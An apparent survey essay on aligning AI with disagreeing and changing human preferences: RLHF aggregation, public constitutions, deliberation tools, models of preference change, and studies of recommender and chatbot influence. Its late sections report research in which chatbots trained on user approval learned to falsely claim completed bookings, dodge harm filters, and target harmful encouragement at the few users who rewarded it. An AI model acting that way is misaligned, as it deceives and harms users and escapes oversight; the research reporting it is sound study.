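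This requires raters to see Z tens of thousands of times as often as X or Y. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a partial answer by Oko and colleagues, who show that in this case a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion that grows only in proportion to β.

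Ranking answers correctly would not be enough either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two reward models can rank all answers identically and still produce different assistants, because training weighs the size of each gain in reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Raters who misreport

In the example with five raters, two of the three who like A best could make A win by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average win share falls from 0.7 to 0.5, below A's 0.6.

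*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method designed for raters with diverse preferences. It proves that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

A method is strategy-proof if honesty is each rater's best policy whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, or 10% with ten raters. As Gibbard's theorem suggests, one such method is to let a single rater decide. If the other nine want something else, only one rater in ten gets what they want.

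Their alternative is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give formality weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 100, the average jumps from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. The guarantee requires plenty of varied data from every rater, and assistants that can adjust each feature independently. A median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If four in five students were mildly against hearing about the Pell Grant, the assistant would leave it out, even if the rest strongly wanted to hear about it.

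No one knows how often raters try this. Someone paid to compare answers may not care what the model learns and may not know how others will vote. The incentive is stronger when the public is invited to shape a system on a subject that divides them.

### Modelling the spread of views

Much of the trouble comes from reducing disagreement to one number, so one remedy is to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of just one. A wide range means that raters disagreed or that the standards they used conflicted.

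They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then showed it pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. When the researchers instead scored each response at the 1st percentile of its range, this fell to 20% for one version of their method and 13% for another. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

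The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, both versions did worse than the standard model, at 31% and 32%. Cautious scoring helps prevent jailbreaks because the answer some raters strongly dislike is also the one developers want to avoid. In political disputes, cautious scoring would favour bland answers, which people may or may not want.

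Another approach keeps several reward functions. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Daniel Halpern and others that chooses a set of functions to match how raters are split. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% of the functions score A higher. The method needs no information about who the raters are, but someone still has to decide what an assistant should do when the functions conflict.

### Different answers for different people

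When people do not all have to get the same answer, an assistant can give them different ones. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method for users who belong to several known groups at once, such as older people and coffee experts. It aims to give every group answers that its members would, on average, like at least as much as any fixed mixture of answers.

They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each of six groups, they compared the benefit its members received with the most that any fixed mixture of coffees could have given them. In the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, though optimal for the population as a whole, left some group worse off than random serving would have. The study was exploratory,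 and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. The losses were small compared with the worst-case bounds, but coffee is not a very divisive subject.

The clustering method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues doesn't need named groups, but assumes that nearly everyone agrees about what each value means and differs only in how much they weight it. That assumption is more plausible for speed and comfort than for fairness. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons.

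Giving each person a different answer can't settle what to do about a bypass, or whether a chatbot should help one user harm another. It may also deepen political divisions, as the simulated Twitter ranking by Milli and colleagues suggested.

### Asking people to agree on rules

Some researchers have asked the public for principles instead of comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a language model on judgements based on a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) took that list from the public. According to *C3AI* (2025), people submitted guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them. The researchers then used the votes to select guidelines, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them.

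According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. Principles are also easier to read and argue about than a reward model. But *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on principles follows any particular one, so public support for a principle does not show that the model follows it.

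*Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the process is a kind of majority rule. If 60% of participants support one list of ten principles and 40% support another, choosing the ten most popular principles gives the minority none of theirs, while a proportional method would give them four. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues that guarantees proportional representation for sets of written statements. However, ten principles drawn from opposing lists might contradict each other.

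The Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) looks for a statement that a group can endorse. Participants write down their opinions. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly people will endorse each one. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and that the system's statements included dissenting views and did not simply side with the majority.

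People can prefer a statement because it is well written, or vague enough to offend nobody. Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants about the subject, so a misinformed group could agree on a mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) sets a more limited aim. It describes common ground as what people accept for the sake of a conversation, not necessarily what they believe, and treats the machine's statements as proposals that participants can reject.

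Deliberation also takes time. *Habermolt* observes that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save effort, but each representative would have to predict accurately what its person thinks and how that person would respond to a good argument from the other side.

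### Agreement instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people should agree on the standards for each system, instead of having their preferences summed. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it.

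The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant could leak a celebrity's medical records. A thousand curious people would each gain 0.01 and the patient would lose 8, so the total would rise by 2 and an assistant that maximises the total would leak them. A contractualist compares the patient's complaint with those of the curious people one at a time. None of them can object to missing out on 0.01 as strongly as the patient can object to losing 8, so on this view the assistant should keep the records private.

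People can also agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of outcomes. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that a chatbot should not give false medical information. Similarly, most participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial considered the moral graph fair even if it did not put their own value first.

Contractualists still have to compare people to judge whose complaint is stronger. Considering complaints one at a time can also seem wrong when many people are affected. If an assistant could save either one person from losing a hand or a thousand people from losing three fingers each, many would say the thousand should count for more.

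A different objection is that real agreements reflect bargaining power. Suppose a company and its users have to divide 10 units of benefit from a recommendation system. Without an agreement, the company would still get 4 and the users nothing. Nash's rule chooses the company's share, x, to maximise (x − 4)(10 − x), so the company gets 7 and the users get 3. If neither side had anything to fall back on, each would get 5. The terms are not fair just because the users accept 3, since they would otherwise get nothing.

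Contractualists usually answer that the agreement that counts is the one people would reach under fair conditions, where nobody could exploit a stronger position. Somebody then has to define those conditions and predict what people would accept under them, and the people bound by the rules may never have actually accepted them. Collective Constitutional AI and the Habermas Machine rely on actual participants, who can object to what the system produces. People the organisers did not invite, including children and those not yet born, do not get that chance.

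## When a person's preferences change, which ones should count?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences.

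Combining Alice's preferences at different times is like combining the preferences of different people, except that the assistant can influence what she later prefers. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then be content with both the fast food and the assistant, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instructions.

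### When preferences only seem to change

Sometimes the two Alices don't really disagree. If Alice has learned that her test results were wrong, she may still want to stay healthy, as she did before, and the assistant can order the food. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a common way to extend alignment methods to changing preferences is to treat every change like this one, as if people were gradually discovering what they had wanted all along.

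Time can also reverse a choice without changing the values behind it. Suppose fast food tonight is worth 6 to Alice and feeling well tomorrow is worth 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Five days ahead, the food is worth 6/6 = 1 and feeling well is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so she plans to refuse the food. On the night itself, the food is worth 6 and feeling well is worth 5, so she prefers the food. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people stick to their plans only if each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. People who know they do not discount this way can bind themselves in advance, as Alice did. But the formula does not show whether Alice judges better five days ahead or on the night.

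Other changes are harder to attribute to new information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention values that drift, that people deliberately cultivate, or that a new way of life transforms. Alice may have known all the facts when she decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live a few years longer. Her new preference is then no better informed than her old one, so the assistant cannot justify following it by saying that she has learned something.

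### Past and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later, and that he has since lost all interest in poetry. A rule that added up his desires over his whole life might require him to start writing poetry, because he had wanted to be a poet for so long. Few people would accept this, which suggests that past desires should count for little once someone has given them up.

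Counting only present desires favours the Alice who wants fast food. But it would be odd, since a 25-year-old who does not care about being poor at 70 still has a reason to save. If future desires count and past ones do not, we need to explain the difference, because today's desires will soon be past ones.

In an earlier paper, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, and that psychological connections can be stronger or weaker. He suggests that past commitments can bind less as these connections weaken. In his best-known example, a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it,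 even if he begs her to, and in middle age he does beg her.

The weak connection between the two men supports both sides. The older man can say that a near stranger's promise should not bind him. His wife can reply that she made her promise to the younger man and a near stranger cannot release her from it. Alice's assistant is in the wife's position. If Alice changes her mind after a week, it is hard to deny that she is the same person and can withdraw her own instruction. After thirty years, the instruction matters less to her, but she also has less authority to cancel it on the younger Alice's behalf.

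In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers choices that may change a person's preferences, such as whether to adopt a child. He suggests that people facing such choices should treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted average of those selves' utilities.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to emigrate. They now rate staying at 8 and going at 4. If they stay, they will later rate that life at 6, and if they go, they will later rate the new life at 9. If present and future ratings count equally, staying scores 7 and going 6.5. If the future rating gets 60% of the weight, staying scores 6.8 and going 7.

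The formula's result therefore depends on the weights, and on whether a 9 from the emigrant means the same as a 9 from the person who has not left yet. Adding up different people's utilities raises the same difficulties. Carroll and colleagues raise two more problems. Someone who resets the weights at every decision may start a plan, such as a long medical training, and later abandon it. And a person's present utilities may already reflect how much they care about their future selves, in which case the formula counts those selves twice.

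### Choices that change the person choosing

Pettigrew's method also requires people to estimate how their future selves will value a life they have never lived. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is sometimes impossible. People who have never had a child cannot know what it will be like to have one, and having one may change what they care about. So they cannot choose by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it.

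One reply is that people can use evidence about others. If 70% of similar people gain 10 from parenthood and 30% lose 10, the expected gain is 4, and an assistant with data on a million parents could make this estimate better than anyone. Paul objects that people who decide this way let statistics replace their own view of their lives. A second objection is that parents judge their lives by the values that parenthood gave them, so their approval does not show that someone without those values should acquire them.

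Agnes Callard gives a more hopeful account of such changes in *Aspiration* (2018). She describes people who work towards values they do not yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student does not yet fully love the music but can dimly see that it is worth loving, which gives them a reason to keep going. If Alice was trying to become someone who enjoys healthy food, her first instruction was part of that effort, and her request for fast food may be a lapse. It may also mean that she tried eating healthily and decided against it. Callard's account helps most when the change is gradual and the person seeks it. But someone watching their first conspiracy videos may also feel that they are slowly learning to see something important.

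People can also stop wanting what they cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what is available without realising it. A girl whose village has no secondary school may stop wanting to attend one, and an assistant that follows her current wishes will not mention a scholarship.

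When someone stops wanting an option she can't have, one test is to make it available and see whether she wants it again, but her new wish could also be an adaptation to new circumstances. Someone who loses their sight and comes to prefer music to painting has not deceived themselves, and Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people can have good reason to act on preferences of this kind. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with those of people who deliberately learn to want what they can have. How a preference formed is therefore important, and a record of someone's current choices does not include that history.

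### A model of a person who changes

In an assistance game, the parameter θ describes what the person wants and stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change in what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Like an assistance game, it has states of the world and actions for the assistant. Its other parts are:

- a set, Θ, of cognitive states, each of which covers everything about the person that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
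- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each θ

The transition rule depends on the assistant's action, so the assistant can change what the person wants. A person in any cognitive state θ can also judge any step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. People do this when they object now to a future in which someone has manipulated them into being happy.

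A policy is optimal for a particular θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original outlook. The original Bob assigns −100 to each step in which the assistant shows him the theories and, say, 10 to each step in which it does nothing. Bob the conspiracy theorist assigns 100 and −100. The original Bob wants the assistant never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it to show them always, so no policy is best for both.

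Carroll and colleagues argue that designers must decide which of Bob's outlooks to use when evaluating each step, even if they treat his outlook as part of the state and write one reward function that depends on it. Once they decide, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the result, though the state may need to include the whole history.

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but is glad of once she has more energy. Her case has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, with different labels. Many people think the assistant should leave Bob alone but are less sure about Diana, yet any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

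A critic could say that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's. For example, Diana may have hoped to become more active, while Bob never hoped to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model cannot directly represent people's preferences about how they change, and suggest adding them. But they doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant information.

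### Eight objectives

To train an assistant in such a setting, designers must choose an objective that specifies which version of the person judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook and the assistant plans several steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but will hate the life if he takes it up.

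| Objective | Who judges each step | What the assistant does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
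| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the assistant must not alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

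**Real-time reward** seems natural because the person living through each moment judges it. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement come close to it, since each click reflects the user's outlook at the time. The totals for Bob are as follows.

| Steps planned | Leave Bob alone | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
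| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A defender of this objective who argues that Bob is better off this way, if the scores are right, must assume that a score of 100 under one outlook can offset a score of −100 under another. The original Bob could block a ten-step plan by scoring the first step below −800, and the later Bob could then raise his own score to restore the plan. Carroll and colleagues note that this contest would never end.

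An assistant that maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, can act against a preference the person holds both before and after being influenced. Suppose someone's ordinary self scores a step at 5 without a nudge and 0 with one, while their nudged self scores the same two options at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer no nudge. Over three steps, an assistant that never nudges earns 15. One that nudges twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the first nudge moves the person into a state in which they give everything higher scores.

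**Final reward** relies on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the assistant even more freedom to influence them, because the earlier self's objections no longer count. Even with a single step, the assistant scores higher by converting Bob, since the converted Bob will approve. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF for language models, in which raters judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them.

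**Initial reward** removes the assistant's direct benefit from changing a person's preferences, but it can lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a client's unhealthy beliefs might keep encouraging those beliefs. Periodically relearning the person's preferences may not help, because someone the assistant has kept in one outlook will say they want to stay that way.

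An assistant that maximizes initial reward, meaning it judges outcomes by a person's original preferences, can also change that person. In one example, Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the assistant encourages him to become one and then to continue. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues show that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, since there is no limit to how much someone could hate the life their earlier self wanted.

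**Natural shifts reward** evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without an assistant. This is meant to avoid locking people into the preferences they start with. Without the assistant, Derek would never have become a poet or learned that he hates it, so he would still want to be one. The assistant therefore uses that ambition to evaluate every step and pushes him into poetry, even though he will hate it.

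**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the assistant from altering how the person changes. This protects Bob and Derek, but often the only action it allows is to do nothing. It would also rule out tutors and therapists, whose purpose is to change people in ways they would not have changed on their own.

With **myopic reward**, the assistant optimizes only one step ahead, so it cannot plan to make people easier to please later. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because Derek likes the first step while he is ambitious. Myopic reward can also make an assistant much less useful, since tasks like helping someone learn a language require planning.

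**Privileged reward** uses one version of the person as the judge throughout. In extrapolated volition, for example, the judge is an idealised version. This works if the designers choose well, but the objective doesn't specify how to choose. Serving the chosen self can also change the person into someone else, as it does if the designers choose Derek the aspiring poet.

The last objective, **ParetoUD**, builds on a debate about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A familiar test asks whether people are better off by their own judgement. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried, as Pettigrew reports, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew's stricter test requires them to approve both before and after, taking some account of their other selves each time. ParetoUD extends this from single nudges to whole policies.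 A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total by that self's judgement and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The assistant then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from this group, treating each self as a separate person.

Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching, but both possible future selves and the undecided Taylor consider staying undecided the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career. It does not require comparing one self's scores with another's, which is an advantage over Pettigrew's weighted average.

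ParetoUD's weakness is that it also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the assistant could recommend Bob a good newspaper. The original Bob scores this at 20 and being left alone at 10, but the conspiracy theorist scores them at −150 and −100. ParetoUD therefore rejects the recommendation, even if no one intends to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The more a person could change, the more vetoes there are and the less the assistant can do.

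### Why changing the planning horizon does not help

An assistant's planning horizon is the number of steps of reward its training takes into account. Some researchers have argued for short horizons, to stop systems from changing people for the sake of later reward, while others have argued that longer horizons reduce the incentive for harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues show how both arguments can be correct.

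A longer horizon gives an assistant time to influence a person slowly and then gain reward from the change. The theorem on this applies to real-time reward in a simplified setting with finitely many states, no randomness and only two possible reward functions for the person, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose the highest average reward per step that the assistant could earn in the long run is greater if it changes the person than if it doesn't. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies change the person.

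A one-time penalty matters less as the benefits accumulate. Suppose an assistant loses 1,000 points because someone resists persuasion, but persuading them raises their approval from 10 to 11 points per step. After about 1,000 steps, the assistant has a higher total than if it had not persuaded them. If the original self's objection were a thousand times larger, this would still happen, but it would take about a million steps.

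The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't cover cases where people give lower scores after the change. But an assistant that affects people in many ways has an incentive to influence them if even one of those ways raises the scores they give.

A short planning horizon does not remove the incentive to influence users' preferences. Suppose clickbait earns a news app 15 points now and ordinary news earns 10, but clickbait leaves readers disillusioned, so everything earns 2 afterwards. An app that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 15 + 2 + 2 = 19 points, while showing only ordinary news earns 30. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system that plans further ahead might also learn how to make people addicted, though they do not claim that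 YouTube's system did so.

There may be no safe intermediate planning horizon. In one constructed example, an AI gains by influencing a person's preferences only when its horizon is 6 to 15 steps. In another, it gains at every odd horizon and never at an even one. Such cases are unlikely in practice, but they show that making the horizon longer or shorter isn't guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence people.

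It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each video using a prediction of how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system optimized only one choice at a time, but the predicted watch time depended on the videos that came later. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

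### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues say that an assistant's policy influences a person if the person's outlook develops differently than it would have if the assistant had always done nothing. This definition includes accidental effects. The natural shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives all rely on the same comparison, so a flaw in the do-nothing baseline would weaken all three.

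In Alice's case, doing nothing could mean two things, and neither is neutral between her earlier and later preferences. If it means that there is no assistant, she orders the fast food herself. If it means that the assistant is there but takes no action, it ignores her request, as she first told it to do.

Choosing a baseline for social media is just as difficult. Researchers have compared ranking algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other ranking algorithms and no platform at all. Suppose a user's interest in politics would be 20 out of 100 without the platform and 40 with a chronological feed. A new ranking algorithm that leaves it at 40 has no influence compared with the chronological feed, but doubles the user's interest compared with no platform. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this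 is somewhat arbitrary.

A bad baseline can also make a harmful system look good. If a lonely teenager would otherwise spend the evening on an app that makes them miserable, a slightly less harmful app might pass ParetoUD's test, since every version of the teenager would prefer it to the first. Unless the assistant could provide something similar, the test would not show that a third app would have been much better for them.

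Carroll and colleagues defend the baseline as useful for theoretical analysis, and advise designers who cannot define the baseline to be especially cautious about influence. That advice is sensible, but it is harder to tell which action is cautious without a baseline. For instance, refusing to answer a frightened person's question can change them as much as answering it.

### Settling for acceptable trade-offs

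Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for an assistant serving a person whose preferences change. Designers can be conservative and accept that their assistants will often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The paper's examples are simple, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail. The difficulty arises even though the model assumes that designers know every reward function the person could have and how each action would affect which one the person has. Real designers know much less, and the difficulty would remain even if machines became far better at learning what people want.

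Teachers, parents and friends help people whose preferences are changing without a theory of which preferences should count, and they usually do it acceptably. AI assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. The comparison has limits, since a friend who oversteps affects one person, while a widely used assistant could make the same mistake with millions.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat the way people's preferences develop as the target of alignment. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's request for fast food may come from a short-term want, while her original instruction expressed her identity. In their view, a system should limit its influence and help people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and acceptable to them on reflection.

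They criticise ParetoUD because it would so often recommend inaction. They also argue that any system that structures people's interactions shapes what those people want, and that societies already shape preferences deliberately, through moral education and campaigns against smoking, for example. This is a strong argument against trying to avoid the question by building assistants that influence nobody. But their own limit on influence uses a baseline that depends on context, so they too must specify what would have happened without the influence. The influence can also produce approval on reflection, since Bob the conspiracy theorist may reflect at length and endorse his new outlook.

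*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers how AI can keep up with change. It observes that personalised assistants can be as static as those with one fixed set of values, because they take the user's current inferred preferences as their target. An assistant that learned a user's preferences when the user was 18 could still be reinforcing them when the user is 30.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concerns people whose moral judgements vary over time. An assistant that updates its target as those judgements vary has to distinguish a real change of mind from noise. Suppose someone approves of a policy in 7 out of 10 answers in January and in 3 out of 10 in June. If they had been answering at random, 7 or more approvals followed by 3 or fewer would occur only about 3% of the time, so they have probably changed their mind. Whether the assistant should act on their new view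 depends on why they changed, and the answers alone don't show whether they thought the matter over or the assistant persuaded them.

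## Do AI systems change what people want, and can that be prevented?

Researchers can test in experiments whether AI systems change people, but few experiments measure preferences. Most measure something nearby that is easier to record. Suppose a town is debating a tax on sugary drinks. A chatbot might change any of these in a voter:

- a belief, such as whether the tax would reduce tooth decay
- an attitude, such as how strongly they support the tax on a scale from 0 to 100
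- behaviour, such as whether they sign a petition for it
- a preference, such as whether they would rather have healthier teeth or cheaper drinks

A person's attitudes, behaviour and wants can each change without the others. A voter who learns that a tax would prevent a lot of tooth decay may start to support it and sign a petition for it, while caring about teeth as much as before. A change in attitude or behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a change in what someone wants.

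### Feeds and predictable users

Recommender systems choose the posts or videos that people see. Russell worries that such a system can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their tastes (summarised in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*). Suppose a reader with mixed interests clicks on 50 of every 100 articles the system picks, while a reader devoted to one political cause clicks on 80. A system that maximises clicks over a year gets more clicks by turning the first kind of reader into the second, even if its designers never thought of this.

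*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed in simulation that the incentive to maximise engagement can lead a recommender system to change users' tastes. The simulated users' tastes lay along a single line. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them towards one point on that line, and a system that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. But the researchers chose the rule by which these users changed, so the simulation cannot show that real people change like this.

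Field experiments have had mixed results. Kanwal and Tran describe two on Facebook. In one, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 people and found small shifts in the emotions those people expressed, which is a change in behaviour. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election read less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But giving up a whole platform is a much bigger change than getting a different ranking. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds around the 2020 election, they found little change in political attitudes. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that re-ranking feeds on X to show more or fewer posts hostile to the other party affected how warmly users felt towards that party.

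These experiments are evidence against the idea that any change to a ranking quickly transforms people's politics. They do not test Russell's claim, because none measured whether users' tastes became easier to predict. A direct test might assign people to different rankings for a year, then offer everyone the same unfamiliar articles and compare how well a model predicts each group's choices.

### Chatbots trained to please

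Developers create a similar incentive when they train a chatbot on its users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest that the weather made the trip a bad idea.

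In another task, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others sensible advice. Among 1,000 users, about 20 would get harmful advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

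The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some tasks. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them instead.

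None of this required long-term planning. Most of the training looked only one or two exchanges ahead, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

Language models played all the users in the study by Williams and colleagues, so it provides evidence about how this training affects chatbots but not about how chatbots affect people. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which seems likely enough. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested flattery on real people and found that those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated the flattering assistant more highly, so training on their ratings would have produced more flattery. However, the experiments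 measured attitudes and intentions, and people can become surer that they are right without any change in what they want.

Tools that people don't consult for advice can also influence them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites research in which writing aids that favoured one opinion changed what users wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

### Fourteen minutes of argument

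*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each group of people changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much more the AI changed them.

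| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in attitude better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims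 that were false.

The AI may therefore have changed attitudes largely by changing beliefs, including by giving people some false ones. But among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

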